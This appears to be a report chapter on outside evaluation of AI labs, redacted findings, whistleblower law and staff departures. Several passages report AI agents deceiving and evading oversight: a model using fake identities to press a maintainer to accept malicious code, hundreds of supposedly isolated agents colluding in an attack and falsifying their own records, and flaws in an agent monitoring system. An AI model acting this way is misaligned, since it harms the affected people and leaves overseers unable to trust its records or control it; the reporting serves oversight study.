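| Must the decision wait | Only if the lab's own policy requires it | No | No | No |

### Inside the lab and inside the government

An internal red team does badly on four of the five questions but can do best on the question of what it is allowed to see, because it can examine a model during training, long before outsiders hear of it. The team's place in the company also matters. In 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team belonged to the policy department, so it did not answer to the researchers building the models, though both groups worked for the same chief executive.

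A lab cannot dismiss the staff of a government institute. But the UK institute described itself in 2024 as a secondary check, not a regulator, and said it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. In August 2024, the American center's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models. The agreements were voluntary, so a company unhappy with the results could decline to renew them.

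Government evaluators also answer to political leaders. In 2025 the British and US governments both removed "safety" from their evaluators' names. The British body began to focus more on crime and national security, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the American change as a break with regulation. A minister can therefore change what evaluators look for without interfering with any particular finding.

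Evaluators who are independent of the lab can also make mistakes. During a UK institute test in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, according to the related-story links in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, but it was investigating its own test, just as labs investigate theirs.

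### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It could therefore survive losing any one lab's goodwill, but it would still need that lab's permission to test its unreleased models.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude to other businesses, so it has more reason than METR to keep Anthropic happy.

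METR's largest study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice a hazard in each one. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

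They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Bot Mutiny, they also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

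METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

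The evidence that remains is much less decisive. It centers on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably believe the acceleration was slight. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as implying that it saw a stronger case than it could publish. That is probably right, although METR cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

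METR was at least free to say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about that division, so the loss of the check may matter as much as the redactions.

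Hiring can also compromise a team's independence. One member of the METR team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Labs want to hire the same few experts who are qualified to criticize them, so such conflicts are likely to happen again.

### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered that more likely too high than too low. But it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator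 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but the public wording placed Anthropic on one side of a line that it privately thought it might have crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if the company decides it has been passed only once the danger is obvious.

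On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. METR may have hastened the announcement, but nothing published proves it. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR reveal the private wording, which it could have redacted.

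METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) said the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. By then Claude Opus 4.6, the main model under review, had been on sale for about three months, so the criticism would have come far too late if the evidence had been needed to justify the release.

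### METR and the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited outsiders from two AI safety groups to study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

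The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed. Outside evaluators therefore have to worry about whether the records are true as well as whether the company has handed them over.

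OpenAI chose the period the team would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore establish much about what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated it. The day before the first visit, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior.

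Access improved when the team complained. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but brought the investigators back to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI paid METR nothing, though METR used about $400,000 of free credits to run its experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR said that no redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

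In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew a severe report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. In the model of speaking up, an evaluator's penalty *C* includes the future access it may lose, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center has less of this problem because programs must give it the data it asks for.

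Another METR employee and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new ones. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this when it published in October. A team that can't return to test a repair has to take the director's word that it worked.

### Time to test

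In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. METR's *Updates* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, so outside testing of OpenAI's models has at least continued.

Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

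Ten days is short, but more testing time might have added less than the internal scores did. Using those scores, however, makes METR depend on the company to have run the right tests and reported them honestly. METR could guard against this by repeating a random sample of the tests itself. If Anthropic had misreported 5% of the 212 scores, repeating 40 of them would have had close to a 90% chance of catching at least one.

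### Secrets, rivals and the case for publishing

Labs have good reason to keep some evidence private, because it could help criminals or rivals. Anthropic's redactions concern rivals, and the argument for them is unusually strong because the study was about acceleration. Publishing how Anthropic speeds up its research could lead other labs to speed up theirs, which would make the problem worse. But the same reasoning would also allow a company to hide almost anything important about how it builds its models, and only the company decides how much to withhold.

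Every outside evaluator is another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The labs have weak points too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

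METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage a leak could do. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames for it (METR, 2026). As compartmentalization usually does, this leaves fewer colleagues who know enough to notice a mistake in the analysis.

Cotra (2026), speaking for herself and not METR, argues for much more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' benchmarks may show only that training has taught a model to do well on benchmarks. In a mature field, an auditor can check a company against an agreed standard and publish little more than a verdict. But where experts still disagree about what the evidence means, they need to see it and argue about it.

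Her argument is persuasive for evidence about how models behave, such as the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for training methods, where publication could speed up the race. METR's agreements already vary along these lines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, but Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

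Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the study at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. That would let a second reader, one the company did not choose, examine the evidence without revealing it to rivals, provided that Congress could keep it secret.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses outside evaluators, and must report how far they took part in assessing a new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that outside evaluators did very little. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident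 reports. Neither law requires an outside evaluator to approve a model before its release.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the state's attorney general could have obtained the full one. That would have addressed the problem of redacted evidence better than METR's agreements do, but the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor, who would have had no power to delay a model.

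## Whistleblowing: legal protection and what happens to those who use it

Employees often know more than outside evaluators, who see only what a company agrees to show them. An employee whose objection has failed inside the project can still blow the whistle, which means disclosing a hazard or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, to a regulator, legislator, board or the public. In the simple model of speaking up, whistleblowing can raise *p*, the chance that someone acts, because the recipient doesn't answer to the director. It also tends to raise *C*, the personal penalty, which whistleblower laws are mainly meant to reduce.

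### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Suppose an engineer tells a government inspector that a waste tank may explode, and her employer dismisses her a week later. Whether a whistleblower law protects her depends partly on her employment status and on what she reported. Many laws protect employees but not contractors or people who have left, although large projects rely heavily on contractors and some people feel free to talk only after leaving. Some laws cover only reports of breaches of a named statute, while others also cover reports of serious dangers to the public.

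Most laws require a whistleblower's belief to be reasonable, but not correct, because few people inside a project can prove that a disaster will happen. As in the brake example, even a very small chance of catastrophe can justify stopping. A law that protected only people who thought an explosion more likely than not would exclude nearly all the warnings worth having.

The law can protect a disclosure to a regulator but not the same disclosure to a newspaper. Lawmakers limit who can receive protected disclosures partly to keep secrets, and the limits are much tighter on classified projects. A short list of recipients works only if someone on it understands the hazard and can act on it.

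Whistleblowers who win their cases usually receive lost pay and damages, and sometimes get their old jobs back. The outcome often depends on who has to prove why the employer acted. Under the American nuclear statute, the Energy Reorganization Act, an engineer who was dismissed must show that her report was a contributing factor. The employer then loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

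Even a generous remedy may not persuade people to speak. Suppose the law would repay the whole loss of the engineer in the earlier example, but she has only a one in four chance of winning. Her expected penalty falls from 20 to 15, so she needs a 15% chance that someone will act. If the only person she can tell is a director who heeds 10% of objections, she still keeps quiet. Another recipient with the power to act would help her more than the remedy does.

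### Hazards that break no law

If an engineer reports that a new AI model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and no law forbids using such a model, her employer can argue that she reported no violation and has no protection. The model may be far more dangerous than solvent dumped in a river, but an engineer who reports the dumping can name the law her company broke.

This gap is worst for new technologies. Legislators tend to write safety rules after an accident, so the first people to notice a new kind of hazard are the least likely to have a rule to cite.

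A law can protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. US federal employees have had this protection since 1978, for disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But every large project has unresolved hazards, and if the law covered all of them, anyone who lost an ordinary technical argument could take it outside the project and be protected. Words like "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent that, but an employee can't be sure how a court will interpret them until after she has made the disclosure.

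### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and left about 54 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in underground tanks, according to GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors. In 2000 the Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn much of the waste into glass. Bechtel hired URS, which employed Walter Tamosaitis as the plant's research and technology manager.

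Tamosaitis was worried about mixing in the plant's pretreatment facility, where jets had to keep thick waste moving inside large vessels. If the jets failed, hydrogen could build up and explode, or plutonium particles could settle together and start a nuclear chain reaction. A design mistake would have been very hard to correct later, because some of the equipment was to stand in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, and some parts had to last forty years without maintenance.

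*Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the dispute began. The account comes from Tamosaitis's own complaint, so it is his side of the story. He had led a study of 28 technical problems, and by October 2009 the project had resolved all of them except mixing. He wanted until September 2010 to solve that one. Bechtel, which stood to lose a $6 million fee if the problem wasn't closed by June, wanted to meet that deadline and announced that the problem was closed.

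On 1 July 2010 Tamosaitis raised his concerns at a meeting of project managers, bringing a list of fifty. He also emailed consultants, hoping they would oppose the decision and publicize his objections. The next day a URS manager took his badge and phone and told him to leave the site.

Emails in the court record support his account of why he was removed. On 1 July Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, wrote to a URS manager: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The manager replied that Walt would be gone the next day. Russo had forwarded a message from the Department of Energy that he was free to use "to accelerate staffing changes". No one person had full control of the Hanford project, but Russo could have another company's engineer removed within a day.

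URS moved Tamosaitis, who had supervised a $500 million program, to a basement office where he supervised nobody. His lawyer said he had no meaningful work for 15 months, and URS laid him off in 2013, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015).

### The safety board's recommendation

Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates hazards at nuclear weapons sites. The board can make recommendations to the Secretary of Energy but can't stop work. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. On 9 June 2011 the board issued Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*.

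The board did not try to judge whether URS had retaliated against Tamosaitis. It found that project staff already knew about the technical issues in his letter and were tracking them. But the letter led the board to examine how the project treated people who pressed such issues. The board concluded that managers at the department and its contractors suppressed technical dissent.

One example concerned how fast radioactive particles would fall to the ground after an accident. The more slowly they fall, the farther the wind can carry them. The project's safety calculations assumed 1 centimeter per second, as the department required. A Bechtel study in July 2009 found that the right figure for Hanford was 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second. Two senior department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study. An expert declined to defend the official figure at a public hearing in October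 2010, and senior department managers rebuked the expert afterwards. In another case, a report in August 2010 undermined the assumption that a chain reaction in the plant was practically impossible. The project did nothing with the report for six months.

One safety expert testified that Hanford staff did not use the formal channel for employees' concerns because they thought the people running it would "bury issues". The department's own review had found that most staff did not fear retaliation, but managers had escorted the staff to their interviews.

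The board asked the Secretary of Energy to take charge of improving the safety culture, find out whether other sites had the same weaknesses, and review how managers had treated Tamosaitis. The department submitted a plan that December. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019), the board closed the recommendation in July 2019, saying the department had adequately dealt with the underlying causes.

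### Five years to a settlement

Tamosaitis complained to the Department of Labor on 30 July 2010, well within the 180-day limit. The law lets a nuclear worker go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within a year, and he did so in November 2011. A judge threw out the case, partly because Tamosaitis had at first named the wrong URS company. The appeals court revived it three years later against the subsidiary that employed him and ruled that he was entitled to a jury. He could not sue the Department of Energy because he had added it to his complaint less than a year before going to court.

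The appeals court also rejected the argument that URS had only done what its customer wanted. Berzon explained that an employer also retaliates if it knowingly removes someone to satisfy a customer's wish for revenge. Without that rule, a project could escape the law by having one company give the orders and another employ the staff.

The nuclear statute protects an employee who has reported an "alleged violation" of nuclear law. A warning that mixers may not work does not obviously allege a violation. The wording did not defeat Tamosaitis's case, because URS accepted that the law protected what he had done, and courts had long applied the statute to concerns about safety and quality. Nuclear work has so many rules that a serious hazard will usually breach one of them. An AI researcher with an equally serious concern could cite far fewer rules.

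The case ended on 12 August 2015 with a $4.1 million settlement. ENR reported that the sum included back wages and about $1.1 million for emotional distress. AECOM, which had bought URS, said it settled to avoid the cost of litigation and "strongly disagrees that it retaliated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). But earlier in the case, its subsidiary had accepted that Tamosaitis suffered retaliation and argued only that Bechtel was responsible.

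The $4.1 million was a very good result by Hanford's standards. Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist whom another contractor dismissed in 2011, won an order for her reinstatement and $30,000 in damages. But even $4.1 million was less than the fee that Tamosaitis said his objections had threatened, and AECOM paid the money even though the fee was Bechtel's. Damages of this size can compensate an engineer but give a contractor little reason not to retaliate against the next one.

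In November 2016 Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay a much larger sum, $125 million, over allegations that they had charged the government for deficient nuclear-quality materials, services and testing, according to the Justice Department's *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly Mischarging Costs* (2016). Tamosaitis and two other Hanford whistleblowers had brought the suit under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. It does suggest a way to challenge hazards that break no safety law, since a company may still break the law by charging for safety work it hasn't done properly.

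### What became of the mixing problem

Energy Secretary Steven Chu spent several days at Hanford with a team of experts in 2012 and ordered full-scale tests of the mixing vessels, according to ExchangeMonitor. Late that year the department stopped building the pretreatment facility, which was about 40% complete. (The Los Angeles Times dates the halt to 2013 and Tamosaitis's warning to 2011, but official records date them to 2012 and 2010.) Over the next six years the department spent another $752 million on the facility, more than half of it on overhead, maintenance and similar costs.

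In July 2019 the department and Bechtel agreed that they had resolved all the technical problems, but GAO found that they had done so only in concept and that nobody had yet designed or engineered the solutions. The safety board's officials thought the new approach to mixing was promising, but still saw deficiencies in how the project dealt with hydrogen and chain reactions, two of the hazards Tamosaitis had warned about. He was evidently right in 2010 that the problem was still open, but the three more months he asked for would have been far too little time to solve it.

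The department has since found a way to bypass the pretreatment facility for the less radioactive waste. It made its first glass from tank waste in October 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *The Hanford Site Begins Solidifying Tank Waste in Glass* (2025). The plant treated 250,000 gallons in the first year, according to The Daily Chronicle's *1 year later, Eastern Washington state plant ramps up radioactive waste treatment* (2026), less than half of 1% of what the tanks held. Treatment of the most radioactive waste must begin by 2033, and its facilities were still being redesigned when the first glass was made, ENR's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* reported. The pretreatment building, on which the department had spent $3.8 billion by 2018, may never be used, according to The Spokesman-Review.

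Some of Hanford's tanks leak, and by some estimates a million gallons have already reached the ground. Every year of delay leaves waste in these old tanks, so the harm *H* of a false hold here includes a safety hazard as well as the financial cost. That doesn't justify closing the mixing problem early, because a plant that blew up or clogged in a sealed room would have left the waste in the tanks even longer.

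### How often reporters suffer retaliation

Surveys give very different answers:

| Who | How many suffered |
|---|---|
| Australian public servants who reported wrongdoing, mid-2000s | 22% said managers or colleagues treated them badly |
| US federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report, 2010 | About a third perceived threats or reprisals |
| US workers who reported misconduct, 2020 | 79% said they had suffered retaliation |
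| Named employees who exposed major US corporate frauds, 1996 to 2004 | 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed |

The Australian figure comes from a large research project led by the political scientist A. J. Brown, and the federal one from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The board found about the same rate in 1992. The 79% comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a business ethics group, which reported 22% for 2013 and 44% for 2017. Retaliation is unlikely to have more than tripled in seven years, so changes in the survey, or in what people count as retaliation, probably explain part of the rise.

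The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales based the fraud figure on cases that became public scandals. Their sample leaves out employees whose bosses fixed the problem when told, so the figure overstates the risk of reporting in general. It may still be the best guide for someone thinking of taking a serious accusation outside a company, because the people in the sample had done so.

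The most believable estimate seems to be that between a fifth and a third of ordinary reports lead to retaliation. All these figures rely on the reporters' own judgment of how others treated them. Some may have blamed retaliation for a setback that would have happened anyway, and others may never have learned that retaliation was why they missed a promotion. None of the surveys covers AI labs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

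In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI stopped threatening to take people's shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he hadn't known about the terms.

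The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focused on illegal activity, were not enough because the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

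### California, the European Union and Congress

Lawmakers have since met some of those demands.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill in Congress |
| Who is covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
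| Which hazards | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Evidence | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Who may receive it | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
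| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Varies by country; the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but the threshold is high. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Employees can also report that a company has broken its own published safety framework. They therefore have more to report when the framework is detailed, which gives companies a reason to keep it vague.

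The act's other weakness is its narrow definition of an employee. A programmer who notices a hazard while doing other work may not qualify, and a contractor does not. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they report a breach of the law. SB 53 does offer more than Hanford's staff had, because it requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send the reporter monthly updates.

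The European rules cover far more people and are the only ones of the three to protect some disclosures to the public. Before going public, a whistleblower must normally report to the authorities and wait three months, or sometimes six, without getting an adequate response. Someone who reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent can skip this step. But the rules protect reports of breaches of the AI Act, so a hazard that the act doesn't address, and that doesn't defeat its purpose, may fall outside them.

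Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It comes closest to solving the problem of hazards that break no law, because it would make a company's failure to respond to a serious danger a violation in itself. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

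On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in part through work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety or alignment. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

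A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they went beyond their jobs. Their accounts differ, because OpenAI seems to have had a different complaint about each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. The letter describes him as trying to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing.
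- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He maintains that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.

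They also deny leaking material to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They mention an internal rumor about the sharing of a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to give outside evaluators greater access. METR declined to comment.

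Nobody disputes that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company, or that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. The dispute is about whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same actions. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI had tolerated such remarks, which counts slightly in its favor, but its account can't be checked because it did not say which disclosures it objected to. It may have had good reasons for this, such as privacy or the sensitivity of the information.

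OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a safety document before sharing it with three outside researchers for comments, and that colleagues often did the same. If staff and managers have twice disagreed about what is normal, the rules are probably unclear, whoever was right in either case.

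Unclear rules may lead employees to stop talking to METR altogether, because they don't know exactly which disclosure led to Korbak's dismissal and so can't avoid only that one. The chilling effect that the three describe could therefore occur even if OpenAI had sound reasons for dismissing them.

Whistleblower law would probably not protect the three safety staff for sharing information with outsiders. They may well count as covered employees under SB 53, but METR is a nonprofit and is not on the act's list of recipients. The proposed federal act has the same gap. The three also don't describe themselves as whistleblowers, since their defense is that sharing information was part of their work. California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a mistaken one.

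The employees OpenAI dismissed would have a stronger claim if they could show that it did so partly because they had warned their managers about a catastrophic risk. To show this, they would need evidence like Russo's emails, which Tamosaitis obtained by suing. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

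## Resignations and collective pressure from staff

An employee who expects no help from the director or the courts can still leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can exit, as a customer does by changing brands, or use voice, which means complaining in the hope of improving things. People who are loyal to an organization put off leaving and try harder to fix it first.

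The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a director has more reason to heed an engineer who might leave. A believable threat to resign therefore raises *p* in the model of speaking up. But the engineer can use the threat only while she stays, and Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. When trucks began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the rail service stayed poor.

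Suppose a team of 20 includes five people who each have a 50% chance of objecting to a hazard, and 15 who each have a 5% chance. At least one person objects about 99% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ × 0.95¹⁵). If the five resign and the director replaces them with people like the other 15, the figure falls to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A director who acts on a tenth of the hazards that draw an objection would then deal with 6.4% of all hazards instead of 9.9%. The resignations help overall only if they lead the director to act on more than about 15% of the hazards that the new team raises.

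Leaving also doesn't protect people from a danger that reaches everyone. A customer who gives up on a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who leaves an AI lab because she thinks its models could kill people is no safer for having left. Hirschman thought the choice in such cases was between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. For example, Leo Szilard stayed on the Manhattan Project and petitioned, while Joseph Rotblat left it. Some people stay because they believe things would be worse without them. They may be right, but this reasoning can justify staying forever, because they will seem more needed as the organization gets worse.

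### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left the company in May 2024. Leike said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups.

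Leike went to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found the company in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure removed seven likely objectors from OpenAI and gave it a strong competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows now consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Even if those researchers are wrong, someone who moves to a more careful lab may still speed up the AI race.

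OpenAI's staff were arguing with their leaders again by 2026 despite the departures, but nobody can say how much harder they would have argued if Leike and Sutskever had stayed.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed this fear more openly in private. He suggested that the remedy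 might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon objected to the race between AI companies as a whole, not to a particular accident or broken rule. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake, but thought it could not withstand the pressure to compete. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he expected this to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

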